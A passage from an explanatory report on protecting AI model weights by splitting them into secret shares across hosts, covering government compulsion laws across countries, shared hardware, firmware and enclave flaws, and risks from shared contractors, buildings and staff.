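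Congress may restore the law before then. The House voted 235 to 191 in April to extend it to 2029, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, but a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 47 to 52 in June. Seven Republicans joined the Democrats in that vote, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). By mid-November, supporters were trying to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but negotiators hadn't decided whether to include it. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the lapse hadn't greatly reduced collection, but urged a quick renewal so that companies wouldn't start refusing. One bill would narrow the definition of a provider again. An owner choosing hosts for several years should probably assume that some version of the law will return.

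### Letters, warrants and defence contracts

The FBI can issue a national security letter without asking a judge. With a letter to a communications company, it can get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records for calls, but not stored content, so it can't obtain a share this way. A letter could help an agency confirm that the owner is a host's customer. The FBI can forbid the recipient to mention the letter, and since 2015 a recipient who objects can make the government justify the gag in court. Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and couldn't publish its full contents until 2015.

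A search warrant reaches further. An American judge can issue one for data that a cloud company stores or processes for a customer, which describes a share uploaded by the owner fairly well. The judge can also forbid the company from telling the customer. But investigators need probable cause to believe that the data is evidence of a crime, so wanting to use the model wouldn't be enough. They might ask for a laboratory's weights if they suspected it of breaking export rules.

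A host could claim it can't extract the share, for instance because it sits in an enclave. Investigators could then turn to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other decisions. In 1977 the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI record dialled numbers. In 2016 a judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI found another way into the phone before a higher court could rule. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year.

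Nobody therefore knows whether an American court can make a company build a tool to defeat its own security. This gives enclaves some legal as well as technical value, because a host that would have to break its own system to copy a share can argue that the burden is unreasonable, which is much harder to argue if copying takes one command.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other customers, and direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. A laboratory that sells access to its model might have to sell it to the military first. It is much less clear whether the Act could force the laboratory to hand over the weights, which it doesn't sell. An order to the hosts would fit the Act even less well, because they sell computing and own the machines but not the weights.

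The Act also lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically.

The Act shields companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order, even if a court later rules the order invalid. A host that gave up its share under such an order could probably keep its whole bond, which should worry an owner relying on penalties.

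### Britain, Australia and China

With a senior judge's approval, British ministers can serve a technical capability notice on a telecommunications operator, a term broad enough to include cloud companies and foreign firms with British users. The notice requires the company to maintain the ability to carry out warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption it applied itself. The government still needs a warrant to obtain any data. A warrant to hack equipment can cover any information on the machine, so it could plausibly cover a share. The company may not reveal the notice without permission, but it can ask for a review.

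Australia passed a similar law in 2018. Agencies can issue a notice requiring a company to help in ways it already can, and the Attorney-General can issue one requiring it to build a new capability. Almost any firm whose online service has Australian users can receive a notice. The law forbids notices that would create a "systemic weakness", but copying one customer's share probably wouldn't create one. Revealing a notice without permission can lead to five years in prison. A company told to build a new capability can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge.

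China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and much vaguer. It requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep its secrets. A host in China could hardly argue that a share fell outside the law, and it would have no independent court to hear the argument. But China also forbids companies to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. Storing a share in China would therefore help protect it from the US government but do little to protect it from the Chinese government.

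### Companies that resisted

Lavabit was an American email service with about 400,000 users. In 2013 the FBI wanted data about one of them, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents about American surveillance. When the owner, Ladar Levison, didn't cooperate, investigators obtained a warrant for the private keys that protected every user's traffic. Levison handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in usable form.

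He did so after two days and shut the service down. He could tell his users that he was closing it, but not why. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in 2014, largely because he hadn't raised his legal objections properly in the lower court.

The case resembles what an owner of split weights should fear. The court made a company surrender secret keys that exposed far more than the investigation concerned, and kept the affected customers from hearing about it. Levison warned them by closing the company, but only after the FBI had the keys. A host that closed in protest would give the owner the same late warning. If it destroyed its share after receiving an order, it could be prosecuted for obstruction.

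Apple had more success in making a dispute with the British government public. In January 2025 the government served it with a secret notice demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. Apple then stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to British users and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by public bodies. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a second notice, limited to British users.

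Apple had lawyers, a huge customer base and eventually the support of the American government, but it still couldn't legally announce the notice, and the public learned of it from a leak. A smaller host might simply have complied.

In 2026 the US Defense Department demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He chose the label, Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the label while the case continued.

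Anthropic and the department were arguing about the terms on which the military could use the models, and the department hadn't publicly demanded the weights. This matters for secret sharing, since a government that can use a model on its own terms has less need to take the weights. Because the demand went to the developer, Anthropic knew what the department wanted, could say so publicly, and sued the department within weeks. It could have done none of this if the department had gone quietly to two cloud companies instead.

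### American data centres abroad

Placing the shares in different countries does very little to keep them out of one government's reach if that government has authority over the companies that hold them.

In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. Microsoft argued that an American warrant did not apply to data stored abroad, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A communications or cloud provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

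The CLOUD Act covers data that a company controls, so it applies to an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt as well as one in Virginia. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate, under oath, that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. The Act doesn't create a new kind of order. Investigators still need a valid warrant, and a company can ask a judge to take foreign law into account.

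An American order can conflict with foreign law. The European Union's Data Act requires cloud providers to try to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data, such as model weights, in breach of European law. An American company in Paris could face contempt at home if it refused an order and penalties in Europe if it obeyed. American judges may weigh the foreign rule but don't have to yield to it. A company whose headquarters, executives and biggest customers are in the United States will usually have more to fear from the American judge.

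Placing an American company's machines abroad can even make things worse, because the American government keeps its authority over the share and the foreign government gains authority too.

### Hosts under foreign ownership

Foreign companies offer better protection, but the weights' owner has to check more than who owns the host. The CLOUD Act covers any provider under American jurisdiction, which may include a French cloud company with an office and customers in New York. Whether that company's American subsidiary controls data held in France would depend on how the group runs its systems. The safest foreign host would have no American staff with access to the share and little American business to lose.

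France has tried to define such a host. Its SecNumCloud certificate for sensitive data limits non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together. Two French ventures aimed at that standard run American cloud software. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, uses Microsoft's, and S3NS, which Thales controls, uses Google's. French ownership means Washington can't simply order Microsoft to hand over Bleu's data, but both ventures still depend on American software.

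Governments also cooperate. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have shared intelligence for decades through the Five Eyes arrangement. If the US government wanted a share held in London, it could ask the British government to use its own powers. In criminal cases, US agreements under the CLOUD Act, in effect with Britain since 2022 and Australia since 2024, already remove many of the legal obstacles to companies complying directly with orders from the other country. If an American owner placed shares with hosts in the United States, Britain and Australia, the shares would fall under three sets of laws, but the three governments might not decide independently whether to demand them.

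Spreading the shares across countries whose governments distrust each other would fix that, and if every share is needed to reconstruct the weights, a hostile government with one share learns nothing about them. But the practical obstacles are severe. A hostile government could stop the model at any time by shutting down its host. It could also get the remaining shares by stealing them or secretly buying the companies that hold them.

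The owner's own government may also object to shares being held abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the first export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have required developers to get a licence to send them to many countries. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. If a similar rule returned, regulators would probably ask whether the shares abroad were enough to reconstruct the weights, though a lawyer could argue that a single share contains no information about them.

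The owner can settle that question by how it arranges the shares. If recovery takes all three shares and one stays in the United States, the foreign hosts cannot recover the weights by themselves. If any two shares are enough and two are abroad, the owner has in effect exported the model.

Washington can also pressure a foreign company without an order. A host needs thousands of accelerators, most of them designed by American firms, and the United States controls their export. A host that expects to buy more may find an informal request hard to refuse.

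### Three hosts in three countries

Suppose an owner places shares in Virginia, Paris and Tokyo, at sites run by three American companies. Later the owner replaces the company in Paris with a French one and the company in Tokyo with a Japanese one, neither of which does business in the United States. Each government can compel the companies under its authority and gain access to any machines on its territory. The table shows who could recover the weights, assuming that the law covers the shares.

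| Governments acting | American-owned, all three shares needed | American-owned, any two enough | Locally owned, all three shares needed | Locally owned, any two enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| France alone | No | No | No | No |
| United States and France | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France and Japan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| All three | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

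If American companies run all three sites, the United States can obtain the weights without anyone's help, whatever the threshold. If local companies own the sites, it can't do so alone, but how much protection this gives depends on the threshold.

If France and Japan each had a 20% chance of agreeing to help Washington, and decided independently, the chance that both would agree would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. That is Washington's chance when every share is required. When any two shares are enough, Washington needs only one of the two countries to agree, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. The 20% is made up, and allies are unlikely to decide independently. If they always decided alike, the chance would be 20% in both cases. An owner who chooses allies that act together therefore loses most of the benefit of requiring every share.

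The table also changes if American courts can reach one of the foreign hosts. Suppose the French company buys a business in Texas and the owner of the weights doesn't notice. The United States could then compel two of the hosts, which is enough if any two shares can recover the weights. The owner would need a contract that requires hosts to report such purchases in advance, and time to move the share elsewhere.

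### What distance costs

A hundred-layer model needs roughly 9,300 rounds of communication between hosts per token, and each round takes longer when the hosts are farther apart. Light in a fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between hosts 1,000 kilometres apart takes at least 10 milliseconds. At that distance, each token requires at least 93 seconds of waiting.

Virginia and Tokyo are about 10,900 kilometres apart. Waiting for signals to travel between them would take about 17 minutes per token, or nearly six days for a 500-token answer, and longer in practice because real cables don't follow the shortest route. Adding that wait would more than double the 12 minutes per token estimated for SIGMA's method.

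Hosts in Paris, Zurich and Amsterdam would be at most about 620 kilometres apart and would wait a little under a minute per token, or about 8 hours for the same answer. The owner could spread the shares across three countries without an impossible delay, but France and the Netherlands are both in the European Union and cooperate closely. Also, European companies could host a share only at today's slow MPC speeds.

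A protocol with a tenth of the rounds would cut the Virginia–Tokyo wait to under two minutes per token. That is still far too slow for a chatbot, but it might be acceptable for a few short jobs whose owner cares a great deal about which governments could see the weights.

### Ordering the model owner instead

Spreading shares across countries may seem pointless when the owner has the complete weights. If the US government wants an American laboratory's model, it can send one order to the laboratory and ignore the hosts, wherever they are. A laboratory that kept no complete copy could still ask its hosts to return their shares, and a judge could order it to ask.

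This objection is mostly right about the owner's home government. Spreading the shares abroad can't give the laboratory a legal right to refuse, but it can ensure that the laboratory hears about the demand. Anthropic's models already run in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, so a government that found a suitable law could try to obtain a complete copy from one cloud company without the laboratory knowing. If the government can't collect enough shares to reach the threshold without going through the laboratory, the laboratory's lawyers get a chance to object, even if a gag stops them from telling anyone else. Splitting the weights between two American clouds doesn't achieve this, because the government can order both to hand over their shares.

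The objection is much weaker when the threat is a foreign government. Suppose an American laboratory serves European customers from a data centre in London that holds the complete weights. Britain has authority over that building and might be able to compel its operator to hand them over, but it would find an order against a laboratory in San Francisco harder to enforce. If London held only one share and the others were in countries that wouldn't help, the British government couldn't get the weights with its own orders.

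A developer outside the United States benefits in the same way. A Paris laboratory that now rents machines from an American cloud could keep its complete copy in France and split the running model's weights so that recovering them requires a share held by a French-owned host. The French government could still order the laboratory to hand over the model. The US government would have to ask the French government for help, put pressure on the French host, or break in.

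## Hardware, firmware and software common to all hosts

An attacker can reach the threshold without a court order or a willing insider by breaking into enough hosts. Two hosts with different owners in different countries may still use the same accelerators, server software and MPC program, so one flaw in any of these could let an attacker into both.

### What two hosts share

Most servers contain a small second computer, the management controller, which lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. It works outside the operating system's control and has full access to the server, as Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains. In March 2025 the security firm Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software from the company AMI, that let remote attackers bypass the login. The Hacker News (2025) listed affected servers from HPE, Asus and ASRock Rack, including the Cray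 XD670, which HPE builds for accelerators. In June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using. It was the first management-controller flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Two hosts that buy different brands of server could therefore both have this flaw.

Nvidia also supplies the accelerators for all five plausible American hosts. In *GPUBreach* (2026), researchers flipped bits in an Nvidia card's memory to gain control of the card, then used a flaw in Nvidia's driver to take over the server. They carried out the full attack on only one card and simulated the bit flips on others. In July 2025 the security firm Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to the accelerators. A malicious program could use the flaw to escape its isolation and control the server.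 Both attacks require the attacker to run a program on the host's machine first, so a host can remove most of this risk by reserving its machines for the share.

The next table covers the layers above the hardware.

| Shared part | What one flaw gives an attacker | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Network equipment | Control of traffic, and a route to the servers | In 2023, attackers used a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE software to take over tens of thousands of devices |
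| Hypervisor, which divides a server among customers | Control of every customer's virtual machine on the server | In March 2025, VMware fixed three flaws that attackers were already using |
| Operating system | Control of the server, once the attacker can run a program on it | In 2024, CISA listed a Linux flaw, about ten years old, that attackers were using |
| Update channel | A way to run code on every customer's machines | In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers |
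| Sign-in service | The ability to pose as an administrator | In 2025, a researcher found a flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID that exposed almost every customer organisation |

The network equipment matters less than the rest because hosts encrypt the messages they exchange, and reading those messages would reveal only masked numbers, not the weights. The CrowdStrike crash was an accident, but a backdoor could have reached the same machines in the same way.

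Someone came close to planting such a backdoor in Linux. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, and traced the delay to xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the maintainer's trust, then hidden code in two releases. The code would let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected servers. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable ones. If Freund had missed it, hosts with nothing else in common might have installed it through routine updates.

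How much two hosts share depends on who they are. Amazon and Google design many of their own servers, security chips and accelerators, and run their own sign-in systems. Smaller companies buy more of these parts, often from the same few suppliers.

### The MPC program

The hosts also have to run the same protocol, which is easiest to arrange if the model owner sends each of them the program. An attacker who gets into the owner's build system could then put a backdoor into every host at once. The attacker could instead steal the weights directly from the owner, but the owner may guard its build servers less carefully than its weights.

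The hosts can reduce this risk by reviewing the source code, building the program themselves and checking that they get identical results. They shouldn't rely on a finished package. For example, part of the xz backdoor was only in the release files, not in the public source code that other developers were likely to read.

Honest mistakes are a problem too. In 2023 the digital-asset company Fireblocks disclosed flaws in MPC programs that more than 15 wallet providers and other projects used to protect signing keys. Some of the programs left out a check on a number that each share holder sends to the others, which let one dishonest holder extract the whole key. Several teams made the same mistake because they followed the same published protocols.

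A flaw in the random numbers would be just as bad. If host B could predict A's random 82 in the earlier example, it could recover the weight without A. Predicting the numbers that mask each multiplication would also expose the weight. Debian had a similar flaw between 2006 and 2008, when a mistaken change to its OpenSSL encryption software left only about 32,000 possible keys of each type and size. With a flaw like that, a single host could recover the weights, however carefully the owner chose its hosts.

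### How long an attacker has

A planted backdoor or a predictable random number generator can expose every host at once. But to exploit a flaw like the one in AMI's controllers, an attacker has to break into each host separately before that host installs the fix. AMI released its fix on March 11, 2025, and 106 days later CISA reported that attackers were using the flaw. Installing the fix meant taking servers offline, so some companies had probably delayed it.

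If recovering the weights takes every share, one host that patches in time is enough to stop the attacker. If it takes any two of three shares, two hosts have to patch in time, so a low threshold makes the owner more dependent on slow hosts.

Shamis and colleagues point out that if providers use different makes of enclave, an attacker needs flaws in different makes that are unpatched at the same time. This protects weights much less, because if the shares stay unchanged, an attacker can copy two of them years apart, using a different flaw for each.

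The owner can restore the need for overlap by changing the shares regularly. For example, it could draw a random 30, add it to A's 82 and subtract it from B's 55. The shares become 12 and 25, which still add up to 37, but the old 82 and the new 25 give 7. If the owner does this every month, and the hosts delete the old shares and their backups, the attacker has to copy both shares within the same month.

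### Enclaves at each host

An enclave at each host should give the owner a second layer of protection. It encrypts the share in memory and provides an attestation, a signed statement of what software is running on which genuine chip. The owner sends the share only after checking the attestation. Enclaves also slow inference far less than MPC, which slows it a thousandfold or more. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on Nvidia's H100 accelerators.

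In 2025, however, researchers published three attacks that defeat enclaves by placing a device between a server's processor and its memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes another, which uses only software.

| Attack | Processors | Access needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Brief physical access | Under €50 |
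| WireTap (2025) | Intel's third-generation Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5, with DDR5 memory | Physical access | Under $1,000 |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD's third-generation EPYC, called Milan | Full control of the server's software and firmware | None |

Maintenance staff or a government could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects every system with DDR4, an older type of memory. Another attack, WireTap, extracts the key that Intel's SGX enclaves use to prove they are genuine, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*.

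The *TEE.fail* attack works on newer machines. Chuang, Seto and colleagues took attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine and used them to pass off an unprotected computer as a genuine enclave. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. A host that did the same could pass all of the owner's checks and receive its share on an unprotected computer.

The manufacturers don't plan to close this gap soon. Intel considers such physical attacks outside the protection its memory encryption offers. It recommends an extra integrity check on newer processors, which can help against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position on the later TEE.fail attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) reports that, according to Intel, a software update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors. The paper suggests that customers approve individual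 processors in buildings they trust, but this doesn't help if they're worried about the building's operator.

Shen and Qin's attack recovers, without physical access to the machine, the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. The attacker can then forge a statement that the machine runs any firmware version, including the latest. Part of the attack uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in startup code that nobody can change after the chip leaves the factory. AMD said it saw no need for action because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. An owner should probably not place a share on any Milan machine. Shen and Qin also note that an attacker can replace a server's firmware through its management controller, so a flaw like the one in AMI's software could help someone defeat an enclave remotely.

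Whether enclaves add an independent barrier therefore depends on the attacker. A host company that wants to steal its own share already has physical access and can afford $1,000 of equipment. An enclave makes the theft somewhat less convenient for that company and perhaps requires another person to know about it. Enclaves are a real obstacle to a remote attacker, although hosts with the same processors share any flaw in them.

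Using Intel processors at one host and AMD processors at the other helps against flaws in one company's firmware, such as the one in Milan. It wouldn't have stopped TEE.fail, because both companies' memory encryption always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address, and the attack exploits those repetitions. Chrapek and colleagues also found that Intel's and AMD's are the only processor enclaves widely available from the major clouds. Among any three hosts that use them, at least two would therefore have processors from the same manufacturer, and a thief would need only those two if any two shares recover the weights.

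The accelerators add another common supplier. In the Intel and Nvidia system described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the owner has to check attestations from both companies. Two hosts with that system would depend on the same two manufacturers. Chrapek and colleagues point out that enclaves protecting a whole virtual machine also contain its operating system. A Linux flaw might therefore open both hosts' enclaves from the inside.

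Still, enclaves are worth having if the owner keeps the shares separate. Chuang and colleagues attacked the Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers all kept the same master key in their enclaves, and got that key by breaking one enclave. If each host's enclaves hold only that host's share, breaking one can expose at most that share. The danger is that an owner will use enclaves to justify choosing hosts it would otherwise distrust.

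### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Evans and colleagues recommended giving the hosts different software stacks, and an owner could go further by having each host write its own MPC program. This assumes that separate teams make different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

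The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right result on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independent failures would produce. In the worst cases, eight programs failed on the same input. One program written in Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one written in California failed on all 323. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

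Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder, so that different people get them wrong in the same way. They warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Their programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience.

AI coding tools make it easy to produce many versions, but those versions have the same problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written in three programming languages by AI systems from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the programs drew the wrong kind of circle around three points.

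The same study found that diversity still helped. When groups of three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In the older experiment, 54 of the 90 pairs with one imperfect program from each university never failed together. An owner could test several versions and choose a pair like that.

Voting doesn't protect secrets. An attacker also searches for the rare inputs that cause a failure instead of sending random ones, so a flaw that appears once in a million tests may be enough. It can use a different flaw at each host. Two separate programs force it to find two flaws unless both teams made the same mistake, which is useful but much weaker than independence would be.

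### Mixing vendors

The owner could also require different accelerators, such as Nvidia's at one host and AMD's or Google's TPUs at the other. Ordinary language models use floating-point numbers, which keep only the leading digits and which different chips can round slightly differently. That would be disastrous for shares, which are huge random numbers hiding a small weight, because rounding off a share's last digits could destroy the weight completely. MPC programs usually avoid this by using whole numbers, which every correct chip multiplies identically. Mixing vendors therefore doesn't change the mathematics, but it does place several demands on the protocol and the program:

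- **Speed.** Accelerators are mainly built for small, low-precision numbers, while shares often take up 64 bits. Some chips have to put together each 64-bit product from several smaller ones, which would slow down both hosts.
- **Random numbers.** In some three-host protocols, pairs of hosts generate the same random numbers from a common seed to avoid sending them. Their programs have to produce identical numbers in the same order on different chips.
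- **Rounding.** After a multiplication, the hosts drop extra digits from their shares. They have to do this at the same steps and by the same rule.
- **Specification.** Both teams need a document that settles all these details, and any mistake in it will probably end up in both programs.

Each host would also need engineers who know its hardware well enough to write fast MPC code, and the owner would have to test every change on both systems.

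Requiring different accelerators wouldn't necessarily rule out the hosts an owner prefers for other reasons. Of the five candidates, only Oracle and CoreWeave don't train rival models, and Oracle rents out both AMD and Nvidia accelerators. The owner could place one share on AMD chips at Oracle and the other on Nvidia chips at CoreWeave. It would still have to check the CPUs and management controllers in both hosts' servers, because CoreWeave's Nvidia servers may well contain AMD CPUs.

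## Staff, contractors, buildings and cloud accounts shared by separate servers

Two hosts that use different chips and programs may still have the same contractor looking after their servers, or rent space in the same building. Anyone who can reach both shares can collect them without having to trust an accomplice, so a thief has to bribe or trick one person instead of two.

### Firms that work for many hosts

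Many companies hire a managed-service provider, an outside firm that runs their computers remotely. Its staff need administrator logins for every client, so someone who breaks into the firm can often break into its clients too.

In April 2017 PwC and BAE Systems described a hacking campaign of this kind, called Cloud Hopper. In December 2018 US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over it, alleging that they worked with China's Ministry of State Security. According to the indictment, the hackers got into one service firm with offices in New York and through it reached clients in at least 12 countries. Hosts in Virginia, Paris and Tokyo that hired the same firm would be exposed in the same way, however little their governments cooperated with one another.

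A small shared contractor can pose a greater risk than all of the hosts' own employees. Suppose 50 people at each of two hosts can copy that host's share, and each has a 0.1% chance of stealing it in a given year. The chance of at least one thief at a particular host is about 4.9%, so the chance of one at both hosts in the same year is about 0.24%. If a contractor also has ten people who can copy both shares, the chance that at least one of them steals both is about 1%, four times as high. The 0.1% is made up, but the contractor would account for an even larger part of the risk if the real figure were lower.

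The owner can forbid the hosts from using the same service firm for the machines that hold shares. Where a host needs outside help, it can open access for one job at a time, have its own employee approve each job, and record what the contractor does. The recording may not help much if nobody understands it. The largest clouds mostly run their own servers, so they depend less on service firms than smaller hosts do, but they still use contractors.

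### Engineers who work through someone else

*A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes an example. The US Defense Department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be citizens or permanent residents, but many of Microsoft's engineers work abroad. For nearly a decade, these engineers, sometimes in China, described jobs to American "digital escorts" with security clearances, who pasted the engineers' commands into the government's systems.

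Escorts often lacked the skill to judge the commands they were pasting. One told ProPublica, the non-profit newsroom behind the investigation, "we really can't tell" whether the commands were malicious. A former Microsoft vice president replied that audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk, and the company said its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' systems or data. ProPublica described an opening for spies but didn't report that any had used it.

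The same foreign workforce could reach several customers. Escorted engineers also worked on a Microsoft cloud for government agencies, and ProPublica reports that the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and parts of the Environmental Protection Agency have used it. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record about whether they use escorts, and Oracle didn't respond, so a model owner would have to ask each potential host directly.

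In September 2025 the Defense Department banned the use of staff from adversary countries and required escorts to understand the technology they supervise. ProPublica reported that cloud companies must also log who gave each command, who entered it and what it changed. A defence law signed in December barred engineers in China and other adversary countries from sensitive Pentagon cloud systems (Dudley and Burke, 2025, *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*).

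These rules would suit hosts too, but a log only helps after the share has leaked. An owner could also ask the host to reproduce a fault on a machine that holds no share, let the outside engineer repair it there, and have its own staff review the fix before installing it.

### Technicians and landlords

Colocation firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty rent out space, power and network connections to customers who bring their own servers. MPC needs so many rounds of messages that hosts have a good reason to choose the same building.

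Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust*, joined two servers with a fast cable and measured a delay of about 1 microsecond in each direction. A 200-metre fibre would add about a microsecond each way. At that distance, the roughly 9,300 communication rounds per token for a hundred-layer model would take about 0.04 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for servers a millisecond apart. Liu and colleagues also rewrote a common MPC program to suit such links, which made it about ten times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a vector.

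By one optimistic estimate, moving from long-distance links to fast local ones could make MPC up to a thousand times faster, though much of that gain comes from better software and more processor cores. Systems already tested on local networks, such as SIGMA, would gain less. Still, an owner who wants a usable service will have a strong incentive to put the hosts side by side.

Liu and colleagues say the safest way to do this is for two large companies to build small data centres in the same city block, each with its own staff and guards. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs only about $500. They know of nobody who has done this.

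Renting from a colocation firm is possible now, but its technicians can physically reach both hosts' machines. The firm doesn't control the software, so a technician would have to attach something to the hardware, such as the devices costing under $1,000 that defeated enclaves. Liu and colleagues suggest cages with sensors that wipe a server's memory, cut its power or destroy the server when someone breaks in, but they leave the design to future work. A host with thousands of accelerators would need to open such cages constantly to replace broken parts, and move its share off the affected machines each time.

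Until someone builds the cages, each host can post its own employee or a guard beside its machines. The hosts would have to use different guard companies to avoid replacing one shared contractor with another.

Separate clouds can also share a building. CoreWeave rents much of its space from other companies. Oracle installs some of its machines in Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's data centres so that those companies' customers can use its databases. An owner might therefore pick two clouds without realising that one is the other's landlord. Contracts should name the building, the landlord and the maintenance firms for each share, and require the owner's approval before any of them changes.

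### Staff who change employer

An engineer could copy host A's share, resign, and take a job at host B a year later to copy its share too. Few people know how to run MPC on thousands of accelerators, so hosts would probably hire from each other, and the job change would look innocent.

Changing the shares every month makes an old copy useless, but the engineer's access to A must end too. Companies sometimes forget to end a former employee's access. Sudhish Ramesh left the network company Cisco around April 2018. That September he got into its systems on Amazon's cloud and deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks. A former employee of host A with that kind of access could copy its current share while working at B.

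Each host should therefore cancel a leaver's logins the same day and change any password or key that the person knew. The owner can also ask each host for the names of everyone who can reach its share and compare the lists. A host may not want to give a customer this list, since it would help anyone planning a bribe. The hosts could instead send their lists to an auditor who reports only the names that appear on more than one list.

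### The owner's own engineers

The easiest way for an owner to set up two hosts is to rent machines at two clouds and run everything itself. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) explains that this defeats the purpose because anyone who steals the owner's login can get both shares, even though neither cloud has both.

Shared access adds risk even when the developer already has the complete weights. A careful laboratory would let very few people near its master copy, but the engineers who keep a service running are a different and probably larger group, and they need access at all hours. If one of their logins reaches both hosts, a thief who obtains it can take the weights without getting past the protections around the master copy.

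Dauterman and colleagues suggest having a separate organisation administer each server, so that the developer can't log in to all of them. This takes time. The Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit that runs one of the two servers in several systems for collecting private statistics, found that even debugging involved organisations with different release processes. Meta initially took months to bring each new advertiser into a two-party computation that measured how well adverts worked.

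The owner's engineers could still get the shares by sending the hosts a malicious update. Dauterman and colleagues propose that an enclave at each host record every version of the program in a log that nobody can edit, so outsiders can see when the program changes and inspect the published code. They acknowledge that a developer could hide a backdoor that reviewers would struggle to find. The owner could give up its ability to send updates, but then nobody could fix bugs. It seems better to require a delay between publishing an update and installing it, and to let each host refuse it.

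### Separation inside one cloud

Keeping every share at one cloud provider would be much simpler, and some published systems assume this. An owner could still separate the shares by putting them in different accounts or regions, which are groups of data centres divided by location.

| Arrangement | What is separate | What stays common | Who can still get both shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts in one region | Logins and permissions | Buildings, hypervisor, key service, administrators, company | A local technician, a cloud administrator, or one court order |
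| One account, two regions | Buildings, machines, local technicians | The login, software, central administrators, company | Anyone who steals the login, a central administrator, or one court order |
| Two accounts in two regions | Logins, buildings, machines, local technicians | Software, central administrators, company | A central administrator or one court order |
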